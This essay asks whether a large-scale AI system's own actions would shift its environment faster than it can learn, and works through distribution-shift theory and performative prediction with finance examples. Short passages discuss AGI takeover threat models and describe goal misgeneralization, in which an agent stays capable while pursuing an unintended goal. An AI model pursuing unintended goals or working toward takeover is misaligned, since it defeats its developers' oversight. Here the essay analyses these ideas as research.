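# Can AI systems learn as fast as they change the world around them?

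## Why would changing the world make an AI system less capable?

Machine-learning systems learn their skills from past examples. A trading model learns from old prices, and a chatbot learns from text that people have already written. The world keeps changing after training, and researchers use the term distribution shift for the difference between the situations in a system's training and the situations it now meets. The cause is usually outside the system, such as a change in seasons, tastes or laws. But a system that acts on a large enough scale can cause part of the shift itself, referred to here as induced change. According to one argument about dangerous AI, a system powerful enough to remake its surroundings would soon be working in conditions that its training never covered, and it would start to fail.

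High-Flyer, a hedge fund firm in Hangzhou that uses AI to predict market trends and help choose trades, went through a small version of this in 2021. One of its funds, which aimed to beat the CSI 500 index of smaller Chinese companies, gained 21.9% in the first nine months of the year. It lost 13.1% in the last three, although the index rose 3.6%, as Shen and Li (2022) report in *China's quant funds become victims of their own success*.

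By then High-Flyer managed roughly 100 billion yuan (about $15.7 billion), and people in the trade blamed its losses on its size. A small fund can buy an underpriced share and hardly move its price. A very large one pushes the price up while it is still buying and down while it is selling, so the gap that the model spotted closes before the fund can profit from it. Other firms with similar models were also making similar trades. Hedgeweek, a trade publication, explains that such funds have to sell at the same moment when sentiment turns. Bloomberg's *China's Top Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Apologizes for Losses* (2021) summarises the firm's own statement, which also mentioned this crowding and added that the AI had chosen its shares well enough for the long term but had timed its trades badly.

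High-Flyer may not have caused all of its loss, because the same months brought the debt crisis at the property developer Evergrande and a wave of new regulation. Analysts at China Merchants Securities found that funds with more money under management earned lower excess returns. This suggests that size itself reduces returns, but it is a correlation and doesn't show how much of High-Flyer's loss was self-inflicted. Shi Ke, a partner at another fund manager, gave Shen and Li a second explanation besides size, which is that AI analyses historical data well but may not react quickly when the market changes suddenly. Such a loss need not last, though at Shanghai Minghong, a rival, the company had to adjust its models after investors had already borne heavy losses earlier that year. Bloomberg reports that Minghong's small-cap product was up about 63% on the year by the end of November.

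### The argument

Scale the story up from a stock market to a society and it becomes an argument about how much damage an AI system could do:

1. An AI system is competent at a task to the extent that the task resembles its past experience.
2. Action on a large scale changes the environment in which the system has to act.
3. The system learns more slowly than the environment changes.
4. So its competence falls, and it falls before the system can do the greatest harm.

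The first three lines are the premises of what one might call the fragility argument, and the fourth is its conclusion. Premise 3 is the one to test, because it compares two speeds that researchers can measure, at least in principle.

The parts of this argument come from different people. For premise 1, Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that for most tasks the practice data don't exist until someone puts a system to work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), credits recent progress mainly to broader and better training data, and doubts that models learn much faster in training than they used to.

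AI companies are betting that a strong reading of premise 1 is wrong. They train models on huge numbers of varied tasks in the hope that the models learn a general skill of getting oriented in an unfamiliar problem, trying something, noticing the error and trying again. A model with that skill would depend much less on having seen a particular task before. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) treats whether the training generalises that far as an open empirical question.

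Premise 2 describes what *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls "auto-induced distributional shift", a shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a crash-prediction algorithm that has learned from summer data encounters snowy roads, a shift it did not cause. In another, a system warns drivers of collisions. When the drivers brake, the predicted collisions do not happen, so the system's warnings have changed the data it goes on to collect.

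The Effective Altruism Forum post *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* comes closest to stating the whole argument. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system of roughly human ability across most tasks.) Its author agrees with a commenter's summary that an AGI's ability to achieve its goals will generalise poorly outside the conditions of its training, just as its good behaviour will, and expects this to hinder a takeover, since no training set exists for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. Another forum essay, *The bullseye framework*, also expects flaws outside the training conditions, but notes the objection that developers may well train a system in many of the skills a takeover needs, such as strategic planning and cybersecurity. Neither argument depends on premise 2's claim that the system makes its surroundings unfamiliar by acting on them, because both treat the task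 as unfamiliar from the start.

The four-step version combines arguments from these writers, and none of the writers is responsible for its conclusion. Reed, for example, explicitly says he does not think superintelligence is impossible.

The fragility argument also has a gap. Under premise 2 the environment changes, but it need not become harder for the system. Krueger and colleagues open with a content recommender, which picks articles or videos for people and scores well when it predicts their clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the people who remain are easier to predict. In the second case, induced change raises measured performance. A system with enough influence might push its whole environment toward conditions it already handles well, much as a company with a dominant product can get its customers to reorganise around it. The fragility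 argument therefore requires most induced change to make the environment less familiar to the system. That is plausible where other people are resisting or competing, as in a market, but much less obvious elsewhere.

### What can shift

Whether a change hurts depends on what has changed, and three kinds matter most here.

An AI system's inputs can change while everything else stays the same. Krueger and colleagues describe a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones. This changes the mix of readers, even though each reader reacts as before.

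The dynamics, meaning what follows from a given action, can change instead. This was part of High-Flyer's trouble. A buy order that once had almost no effect on the price now moved it, so the same action in what looked like the same situation led to a worse result.

The goal, or what counts as doing well, can change too. After its losses, High-Flyer aimed to hold less concentrated positions, and by that standard a portfolio that the old models ranked first may rank low. This change was also induced, since the people in charge made it in response to the losses.

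For systems that only predict, statisticians define the first two kinds using probabilities. Let *x* be the input and *y* the correct answer. A covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), how often each input turns up. A concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), so the same input now calls for a different answer. An example of concept shift is a person who sees a false story several times, comes to believe it, and now clicks on more like it. The distinction matters for the speed of learning because a pure covariate shift only requires the system to extend its old knowledge, while a concept shift makes some of that knowledge false and can lead to confident errors.

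*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) covers systems trained by trial and reward. It divides each step of interaction into five parts that can change: the starting state, how the system observes that state, how its chosen action is carried out, what the action leads to, and the reward. It also separates changes that happen between training and use from changes that happen while the system is working. No single learning method did best under every kind of change, either in the published benchmarks the paper examines or in its own experiments in small grid worlds. A claim that a system "adapts to distribution shift" is therefore incomplete until we know which part shifted and when. The changes an AI system causes could affect any of the five parts, and they happen while the system is in use.

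### Losing the skill, or keeping it for the wrong end

A shift can make a system lose competence, so that it can no longer bring about the results it used to. It can also leave the system competent but pursuing something its designers did not intend. Only the first kind of failure supports the fragility argument. In *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) call the second kind goal misgeneralization. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to run and jump through a level to reach a coin. When researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the end of the level, the agent still jumped over the obstacles perfectly well, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level instead of pursuing its apparent goal.

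If dangerous systems fail like the CoinRun agent, distribution shift offers no protection and may make them more dangerous, because they stay capable but don't do what their designers intended. The argument works only if distribution shift makes systems less capable, which for the CoinRun agent would mean getting worse at jumping.

An automated system can disrupt its surroundings without becoming less capable, though the failure may look like a loss of capability. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. A rule of that form sells faster when trading is heavier, and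 during the crash and rebound, volume per minute ran at nearly eight times its earlier level. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in about thirteen minutes, while the price fell 5.1%. Simple as it was, the program did what its instructions required. The flaw was that those instructions left out the price.

High-Flyer's quarter is mixed evidence that change makes a system less capable. The bad timing was a loss of skill. But the firm also said that its models tended to take on more risk in search of higher returns when markets swung wildly, which deepened the losses. That looks more like a system faithfully pursuing an objective that put too little weight on risk. Any evidence that a system "broke down" under change counts for premise 3 only if the system lost skill, rather than pursued a flawed objective.

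### Where a model can learn

Learning in a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, happens in several places and at very different speeds, but Premise 3 treats it as one process.

In pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. Each error slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Later training adjusts the same weights to make the model better at useful work. Experts write good solutions for it to imitate. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task hundreds or thousands of times, a checker picks out the successes, and training makes those more likely. Both stages usually end before release, so what the model learns in them is about a world in which it has not yet acted.

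A model in use can still learn from its context, the text and other material in its current input. Given the rules of an invented game and a few sample moves, it may play passably with no change to its weights. This in-context learning requires very little experience, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends unless something saves it, and keeping it takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model released by Meta, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context, whereas pretraining stores about 0.075 bits per token in the weights.

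Developers can also let the weights change during use. Test-time training updates some of them on the task or input at hand. Continual learning is more ambitious and aims to learn from a long stream of experience while keeping earlier skills and the ability to learn more. A modest form of learning during use is already in a commercial product. Cursor Tab, a feature of a programming tool that suggests edits, keeps training on which of its suggestions programmers accept.

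The last place is external memory, such as notes or a database that the surrounding software saves and later feeds back to the model. The model itself doesn't change, so the notes help only as far as it can use them in context. Patel doubts that real skills can build up this way. He compares it to a first-time saxophone player who writes down what went wrong and hands the page to another beginner.

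These places differ in how much experience they need, but that alone does not settle how fast a system recovers from a change. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Adaptation speed is how quickly performance recovers in clock time. Roughly,

recovery time ≈ experience needed after the change ÷ experience arriving per day,

plus whatever time the update itself takes. Updating weights is very inefficient in samples, yet Cursor Tab receives more than 400 million requests a day, all of them training the same kind of prediction. Suppose it needed a million fresh examples to adjust to some new habit among programmers. At that rate they would arrive in under four minutes. Now suppose that a far better learner needed only ten examples, but that each was a company's quarterly result. It would wait two and a half years.

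Experience can also come from simulation, which makes it harder to count. According to Patel, EfficientZero, a game-playing program, would likely beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. But for every step in the real game, the program plays out dozens of games internally, so it learns quickly only if those simulated games aren't counted. For premise 3, only real play and elapsed time matter, provided that the simulation still matches the world after the change.

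A widely used AI system changes its surroundings more than a small one does, but it usually also gets more experience of the result. How much the extra experience makes up for the extra change depends on the work. For example, each new Cursor Tab user brings fresh examples. When High-Flyer grew, its orders moved prices further, but it still had only one market to learn from, one day at a time.

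## How fast must a system learn to keep up with a changing world?

Premise 3 of the fragility argument compares the speed of learning with the speed of change but gives no way to convert one into the other. A simple tracking model provides one. Suppose a fund wants to know how far its own orders push up the price of a share. The true effect rises by a small amount *v* with every trade because the fund keeps growing. Each trade gives the fund one reading of the effect, with random noise of variance *s*² (the average squared size of the noise). After each reading, the fund moves its estimate toward the reading by a fraction *a* of the difference between them.

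If *a* is small, the estimate averages over many readings, which cancels out most of the noise but includes many readings that are out of date. A larger *a* makes the estimate more current but also noisier.

### The tracking model

Call the gap between the true figure and the estimate *e*. One correction, followed by one move of the target, gives

new *e* = (1 − *a*)·*e* + *v* − *a*·noise.

Without noise, each correction removes *a*·*e* from the gap *e* and each move adds *v*, so the gap stops growing once *a*·*e* equals *v*. The estimate then trails the target by *v*/*a*.

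The noise makes the estimate wobble around that lagging position. If *r* is the variance of the wobble, each correction shrinks the old wobble and adds some fresh noise, so in the long run *r* = (1 − *a*)²·*r* + *a*²*s*². The solution is *r* = *a*·*s*²/(2 − *a*), or about *a*·*s*²/2 when *a* is small. The expected squared error in predicting the next true value is therefore

error ≈ *v*²/*a*² + *a*·*s*²/2,

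where the first term is lag and the second is noise. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves a bound with the same two terms for a much wider class of updates, plus a term for a bad starting estimate.

Setting the derivative with respect to *a* equal to zero gives the best correction, *a* = (4*v*²/*s*²)^(1/3). The error is then about 1.19·(*v*·*s*²)^(2/3), one third of it lag and two thirds noise.

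When *s* = 1 and the target moves by 0.001 per step, the learner should correct about 1.6% of each difference. Its squared error then settles at about 0.012, a typical miss of 0.11. If the target moves ten times as fast, the best correction is about 7.4% and the squared error is 0.055, a typical miss of 0.24. At the slower speed, a model that started with a perfect estimate and then stopped learning would do worse than the learner after about 110 steps. After 1,000 steps it would be off by 1, and its error would keep growing.

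In this model, there is no critical speed of drift at which a learner that keeps learning suddenly fails. Drift that is ten times faster makes the typical error a little more than twice as large. Whether that matters depends on how much error the task allows, and halving the allowable error cuts the allowable drift by a factor of eight.

Khodadadian proves that no estimator can improve on the two-thirds power for the worst path among those whose squared movements add up to no more than a fixed total, even if it is given all the later readings in advance. The proof requires moderate drift (in this model, no more than about a sixth of *s* per step) and establishes only the power. The constants in his upper and lower bounds are 2 and 1/4096, so a better rule may still reduce the error by a constant factor. Baby and Wang (2019), in *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, give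 the same scaling for targets that move by at most a fixed amount per step. If the target is known to move in a straight line, a learner could do better by subtracting the predicted drift.

### More experience, and more copies

The error depends on *v* and *s*² only through their product. Averaging ten independent readings per step divides the noise variance by ten, which exactly offsets a tenfold increase in drift. Taking the readings one after another works equally well, because the target then moves only a tenth as far between readings. A more sample-efficient learner that extracts ten times as much information from each reading gains the same advantage. At equal noise, a system that gets a result every day can tolerate about 90 times as much drift as one that gets a result every quarter, for the same error.

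This matters for AI because developers can run many copies of a system at once. If *k* copies each push the environment by *v* per step in the same direction, the total drift is *k*·*v* per step. If the copies pool their readings, the noise variance falls to *s*²/*k*, so the product of drift and noise variance stays at *v*·*s*² and the error is the same as for one copy. If they can't pool, the error grows by a factor of *k*^(2/3). The table shows this calculation for 100 copies, with two variations.

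| 100 copies | Total drift | Noise variance | Squared error, compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the same way, pool independent readings | 100*v* | *s*²/100 | unchanged |
| Push the same way, no pooling | 100*v* | *s*² | about 21 times |
| Push the same way, pool readings whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 | 100*v* | about *s*²/9 | about 5 times |
| Push in random directions, pool independent readings | about 10*v* | *s*²/100 | about a fifth |

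The third row is probably closer to reality than the first, because copies of one model are likely to make similar errors in the same situation, and averaging can't remove an error that they all share. Even if the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, averaging 100 copies reduces error only about as much as averaging nine independent estimates. Errors that persist over time have a similar effect. In Khodadadian's model, the unavoidable squared error roughly doubles if each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before.

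The last row applies only if the copies' effects mostly cancel out, but the crowding among China's quant funds in 2021 suggests that similar models often push in the same direction. High-Flyer, with only one market to learn from, seems to fit the second row best.

### A budget for change

*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) treats a much broader problem than the tracking model, which has one moving number and a simple measure of error. In each of *T* periods, a decision maker chooses an action and incurs a cost. The cost function, which gives the cost of every possible action, is unknown and may change between periods. The decision maker sees only a noisy measurement of the cost it incurred, or of the slope of the cost function at its chosen action.

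A variation budget, *V*, limits how much costs can change in total. The change between two consecutive periods is the largest change in the cost of any single action, and the sum of these changes over all periods may not exceed *V*. Because the budget restricts only the total, the changes can be a steady drift, a few jumps or any mixture. The budget also allows for an opponent who picks each new cost function in reaction to the learner's actions, as long as the total stays within *V*.

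Dynamic regret measures performance as the learner's total cost minus that of an oracle that knows every cost function in advance and always picks the best action. For convex costs (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms) and noisy readings of the slope, the lowest achievable regret is of order *V*^(1/3)·*T*^(2/3). "Strongly convex" in the table means that the bowl is properly curved everywhere, which makes its lowest point easier to find. The last column applies the formulas to *T* = 10,000 periods and a budget of *V* = 10, ignoring constants.

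| Costs and feedback | Regret in a fixed world | Regret in a changing world | Example, fixed → changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, noisy slope | √*T* | *V*^(1/3)·*T*^(2/3) | 100 → 1,000 |
| Strongly convex, noisy slope | log *T* | √(*V*·*T*) | 9 → 316 |
| Strongly convex, noisy cost | √*T* | *V*^(1/3)·*T*^(2/3) | 100 → 1,000 |

Dividing the first result by *T* gives an average regret per period of order (*V*/*T*)^(1/3). This falls towards zero only if *V* grows more slowly than *T*. If the world keeps changing by a fixed amount per period, *V* is proportional to *T*, and Besbes and colleagues prove that every learner then falls short of the oracle by some constant average amount per period.

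That does not support premise 3, because the constant rate can be small. The tracker in the first example also never catches its target, but it stays about 0.11 away, which is good enough for many tasks. The theorem rules out catching up completely, which is a much weaker conclusion than a loss of competence.

### Why the cube root appears

The proof that a learner can achieve *V*^(1/3)·*T*^(2/3) divides time into blocks of length *B*. In each block, the learner starts over and treats the world as fixed. It does worse than the oracle for two reasons.

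The system has to find a good action from noisy feedback, and it loses about √*B* in reward per block while doing so. Over *T*/*B* blocks, the loss adds up to about *T*/√*B*.

Even the best single action for a block is sometimes wrong, because the costs change during the block. If they change by some amount, an action that was best at the start can end up worse than the new best action by at most twice that amount. Over all blocks, this adds at most 2·*B*·*V*.

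Longer blocks reduce the regret from searching but increase the regret from being out of date. The two balance when the block length *B* is about (*T*/*V*)^(2/3), and each then equals *V*^(1/3)·*T*^(2/3) up to a constant. With 10,000 periods and a budget of 10, this gives 100 blocks of 100 periods and a regret of about 0.1 per period.

The lower bound also uses blocks, but an opponent sets them. At the start of each block, the opponent tosses a coin to choose between two nearly flat cost functions. One slopes slightly up and the other slightly down, so their best actions lie far apart. In the example, slopes of +0.1 and −0.1 stay within the budget. If each reading of the slope has noise of variance 1, a learner that averages 25 readings will still guess the direction wrong about 31% of the time. After all 100 readings, it will be wrong 16% of the time. Steeper slopes would be easier to tell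 apart, but the budget would allow fewer switches between them. No learner can avoid these errors, because the opponent tosses the coin again before there are enough readings to identify the slope reliably.

The restarting method needs to know *V* in advance, and a wrong guess can greatly weaken its regret guarantee. In an example from Besbes and colleagues with strongly convex costs and noisy cost readings, the learner assumes *V* is constant when it actually grows as *T*^(1/4), which raises the upper bound on its regret from order *T*^(3/4) to order *T*^(11/12).

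Later work showed that not knowing how fast the world changes is, in theory, a fairly small handicap. The method in Wei and Luo (2021), *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, runs copies of a base algorithm over different lengths of time and restarts when it detects that the world has changed. Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, adapted this method to the setting with noisy cost readings and reached the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing *V*. For prediction, *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a method that chooses how many recent samples to learn from and does nearly as well as if it had known the drift.

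However, a learner has to keep making large enough corrections. Standard methods for a fixed world make smaller corrections as experience builds up, since each new observation should matter less. Besbes and colleagues show that these methods can perform poorly when the objective changes, and that corrections must be larger when the variation budget is larger.

### Steady drift and sudden breaks

A sudden change can be harder to track than a gradual one of the same total size. In the tracking model, a drift of 0.001 per step moves the target by 1 over 1,000 steps. Suppose instead that the target stays still and then jumps by 1 all at once. A learner tuned for the drift, correcting 1.6% of each difference, needs about 43 steps to close half the gap. Over the whole period, the squared error due to lag totals about 32 with the jump, compared with 4 with the steady drift. Nearly all of the 32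 accumulates in the first hundred steps or so after the jump.

A learner that detects the jump can discard its old readings and start a new average. After 84 new readings, its squared error has fallen to 0.012, the level at which the tuned tracker settles under steady drift. If the tuned tracker continues without restarting, its error at that point is about six times as large. This comparison leaves out the time needed to detect the jump, which is short for a jump much larger than the noise and long for a small one.

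Baby and Wang prove that this difference is general. Methods that apply a fixed rule to past data, such as moving averages and gradient descent with scheduled restarts, reach the best possible rate when movement is spread evenly, but not when it comes in bursts. For a target whose total movement stays bounded over *n* steps, the cumulative squared error of these methods grows at least as fast as √*n*, while the best methods achieve *n*^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, √*n* is 1,000 and *n*^(1/3) is 100. Baby and Wang's algorithm reaches the better rate by restarting its average whenever it detects enough movement in the data.

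Sudden changes can cause less regret than gradual ones. The regret of Wei and Luo's algorithm is of order √(*L*·*T*) or *V*^(1/3)·*T*^(2/3), whichever is smaller, where *L* is the number of changes, *V* is their total size and *T* is the number of periods. Over 10,000 periods, four changes of size 1 give about 200 by the first formula, and the same total change spread over every period gives about 740 by the second. The first formula doesn't depend on the size of the changes, because a learner that starts afresh has the same amount to learn however far the world has moved. An AI system that transformed its surroundings once and then left them alone could relearn them. The fragility argument depends on the system continuing to transform them, which would cause a permanent error.

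### What the results assume

All of these learners know what kind of thing they are tracking. The fund in the example knows that one number describes its effect on the price, and only has to keep that number up to date. Real environments have many more unknowns, and estimating each one takes data. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) studies a learner whose reward depends on *d* unknown numbers and who sees only the reward of the action it chose. The best achievable regret has the same form as before, multiplied by *d*^(2/3). With 1,000 unknowns instead of one, it is 100 times as large.

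A similar relationship holds for learning to sort things into two classes. As *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) recounts, the expected error grows with the cube root of the product of drift and VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of rules can fit. A family with ten times the VC dimension can therefore tolerate only a tenth of the drift for the same error. Faster corrections won't remove error caused by a change that the family can't represent.

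Convexity is another strong assumption, because the loss functions of large neural networks have many dips. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) instead limits the total change in the slope, and again assumes that the average change per period shrinks to zero. Its standard of success is a point where the slope is zero, which may not be the best action available.

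The classical results also assume that the learner can move freely once it knows where to go. *When Is Tracking Affordable?* (Ridham Patel, 2026) instead limits how far the learner can move in total. The target alternates between the two ends of a range, and the learner knows its whole path in advance. In experiments lasting from 250 to 8,000 rounds, a learner allowed a quarter of the movement it needed lost about half of the maximum possible amount per round, however long the experiment ran. With no limit, the loss fell from 6% in the shortest experiments to about 1% in the longest. A large fund has the same problem when it knows exactly which shares it should hold but can't switch to them without moving their prices.

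For dangerous systems, the most important fact about regret is that it is a sum, so good decisions later can make up for a bad mistake today. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially try everything. If a learner has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each round, its average error is low, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 10⁴⁴. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) concludes that when damage is irreversible, total regret itself must approach zero as the time horizon grows.

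Plaut and colleagues study a learner that may ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's way of acting belongs to a family that the learner could master if mistakes were harmless, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help can fall towards zero.

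## What happens when the learner itself causes the change?

In the tracking model, the target moves at a pace that doesn't depend on the learner. In the fragility argument, the learner causes the target to move, so each correction can set off the next change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of this case, calling a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

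The theory describes the world's reaction with a distribution map, D(*θ*), where *θ* is the model's parameters and D(*θ*) is the distribution of the data that the world produces once that model is in use. In ordinary machine learning, D is the same for every *θ*. Here it varies with *θ* but not with time, so deploying the same model again produces data from the same distribution. All distribution shift in this theory is therefore induced change.

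### Retraining in one dimension

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives videos with high predictions better placement. Suppose people would watch one video for 1 minute on its merits, and each minute of predicted viewing adds *e* minutes through better placement. If the platform predicts *θ*, the average viewing time is 1 + *e*·*θ*. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction for a batch of data is its average, so each retraining replaces *θ* with 1 + *e*·*θ*.

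| Retrainings so far | Prediction, *e* = 0.5 | Resulting average | Prediction, *e* = 1.2 | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 5.37 | 7.44 |

When *e* is 0.5, the error halves with each retraining, and the prediction approaches 2 minutes, the only value that stays correct after the platform acts on it. When *e* is 1.2, the error grows by a fifth each time. The only prediction that would stay correct is then −5 minutes, which is impossible for a video, and each retraining moves the prediction further from it.

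More data per round would not help in the second case, because the table already assumes that the platform learns the exact average after every deployment. Retraining more often makes the error grow faster. If viewers react at once, a platform that retrains daily builds up in one week the error that a weekly schedule would take seven weeks to reach. The error keeps growing until the viewers' reaction flattens out, which must happen eventually because viewing time can't grow forever.

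The tracking model had no critical speed of drift. This one has a threshold at *e* = 1, but it is a threshold in how strongly the world reacts to the learner's model, not in how fast the world changes.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem extends this threshold to models with many parameters. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity, *ε*, limits how much the data can change. If two models are a distance Δ apart, the data they lead to are at most *ε*·Δ apart. (The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that points have to move to turn one into the other.)
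- The smoothness, *β*, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change.
- The curvature, *γ*, is the least rate at which the slope of the loss rises as a model moves away from its best setting.

Two models a distance Δ apart produce data that differ by at most *ε*·Δ, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *β*·*ε*·Δ. Because the slope rises by at least *γ* per unit of distance, retraining each model on the data it produced leaves the two at most (*ε*·*β*/*γ*)·Δ apart. If *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, every retraining brings the two closer, and all starting points lead to the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively stable, since retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

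For squared error in the video example, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that *e* is below 1. Convergence slows as *e* approaches 1. Shrinking the gap to less than 1% of its initial size takes seven retrainings when *e* is 0.5 and 44 when *e* is 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. Without a limit on sensitivity, a small change in the model can cause a large change in the data. If the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. A loss without curvature, such as a straight line, has its lowest point at one end of the permitted range, so a tiny change in the data can tilt the line the other way and move the best model to the opposite end. In the paper's example, the model jumps between −1 and 1 however weakly the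 data react to it. Without smoothness, the slope of the loss can change abruptly, and a small shift in the data can also move the best model a long way.

The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining may also converge when the condition isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 people from a public credit data set. Applicants could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and did not converge when they were easy to change. A version that took one small corrective step per round also converged when applicants reacted weakly, although none of the tested settings met the paper's condition for that method.

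The applicants' behaviour in this simulation came from a formula, as it does throughout the field. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say they know of no data set that records how a real population reacted to a range of different models. So there is little direct evidence about which side of the threshold real systems are on. One real case doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite a study of public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help. Actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff, so a small change in a student's predicted chance can have a large effect on whether they graduate.

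### Stable is not the same as best

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might have an even lower loss on the different data it would produce. The model with the lowest loss on its own data is called performatively optimal.

In the video example, retraining settles on the prediction with the lowest error, but Perdomo and colleagues give another example in which it doesn't. They describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 60% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 63.3%, which is exactly right for the coin it produces. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 70%, although the coin then lands heads only 65% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the squared error by more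 than the exaggeration adds.

If the loss has enough curvature and the world reacts only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal models are close together. Otherwise they can be far apart, and Farina and Perdomo point to earlier work with worst cases in which the stable model has the highest loss of all. A learner that retrains until its model stops changing may therefore end up with a bad model. Finding the optimal model usually requires knowing how the world would react to models that nobody has deployed yet.

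### When to deploy

A learner can update its model on every new piece of data without releasing each new version. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares greedy deployment, which releases the model after every sample, with lazy deployment, which collects more and more samples between releases. Only a release changes the world, so under the lazy schedule the data distribution stays fixed while the model learns from it.

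Both methods reach the stable point if *ε* is below *γ*/*β*. To get within a squared distance of 1/10,000, the greedy method needs on the order of 10,000 samples and 10,000 releases. If the number of samples between releases grows as the square of the release number, about 100 releases are enough, but they use about a million samples. If it grows as the fourth power, the figures are about 10 releases and 100,000 samples. (These figures leave out constants and small corrections.)

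When a learner causes change, it can become worse at following changes it did not cause. For greedy deployment, feedback reduces the effective curvature from *γ* to *γ* − *ε*·*β*. In the video example, a platform that corrects a fraction *a* of each error closes its distance to the stable point at a rate of only *a*·(1 − *e*). If viewers' tastes also drift for outside reasons, the prediction lags 1/(1 − *e*) times as far behind as it would without feedback, which is ten times as far when *e* is 0.9.

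In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' experiments, greedy deployment did better when reactions were weak and lazy deployment did better when they were strong. This held for a simulated average like the one in the video example and for the credit-scoring simulation. In the credit test with the strongest reactions, which were far beyond the guaranteed range, lazy deployment did clearly better, and collecting more data between releases helped further. Waiting has a drawback that these tests leave out, because an old model stays in use while the world changes for other reasons.

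The direction of the reaction also matters. Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves wrong, since drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicts will be fast. Suppose a trip takes 22 minutes minus 1.2 times the predicted time, so a prediction of 10 minutes comes true. An app that starts at 11 and then always predicts the latest trip time gives 8.8, then 11.4, then 8.3, and the swings keep growing. If it moves only halfway to each new result, it predicts 9.9 and then 10.01, so slower learning works here when faster learning fails. Slower correction doesn't help the video platform with *e* = 1.2, though, because every correction, large or small, pushes the prediction further in the same direction.

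### Worlds that react slowly

The discussion so far has assumed that people react fully before the next retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new scoring model treats them. If each round lasts two years, the seven retrainings needed when *e* is 0.5 take fourteen years. The survey reports no known solution to this delay when the data must come from the real world.

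Farina and Perdomo describe a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which the data move only part of the way to their new state in each period. Suppose viewers close a fifth of the distance every day and *e* is 0.5. A platform that retrains daily gets about 10% closer to the stable prediction each day. Retraining every hour would barely speed this up, because the viewers' own rate of change is now the limit. But the platform's predictions are nearly right throughout. When it predicts 1 minute, viewers watch for 1.1 minutes that day, and the next retraining corrects the difference. If the platform retrained monthly, viewers would be watching for almost 1.5 minutes by the first correction.

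A quick learner can therefore stay competent in a slowly reacting world while that world is still changing. Premise 3 of the fragility argument depends on this comparison of speeds. With *e* = 1.2, the error still grows when the world reacts slowly, but by 4% a day instead of 20%.

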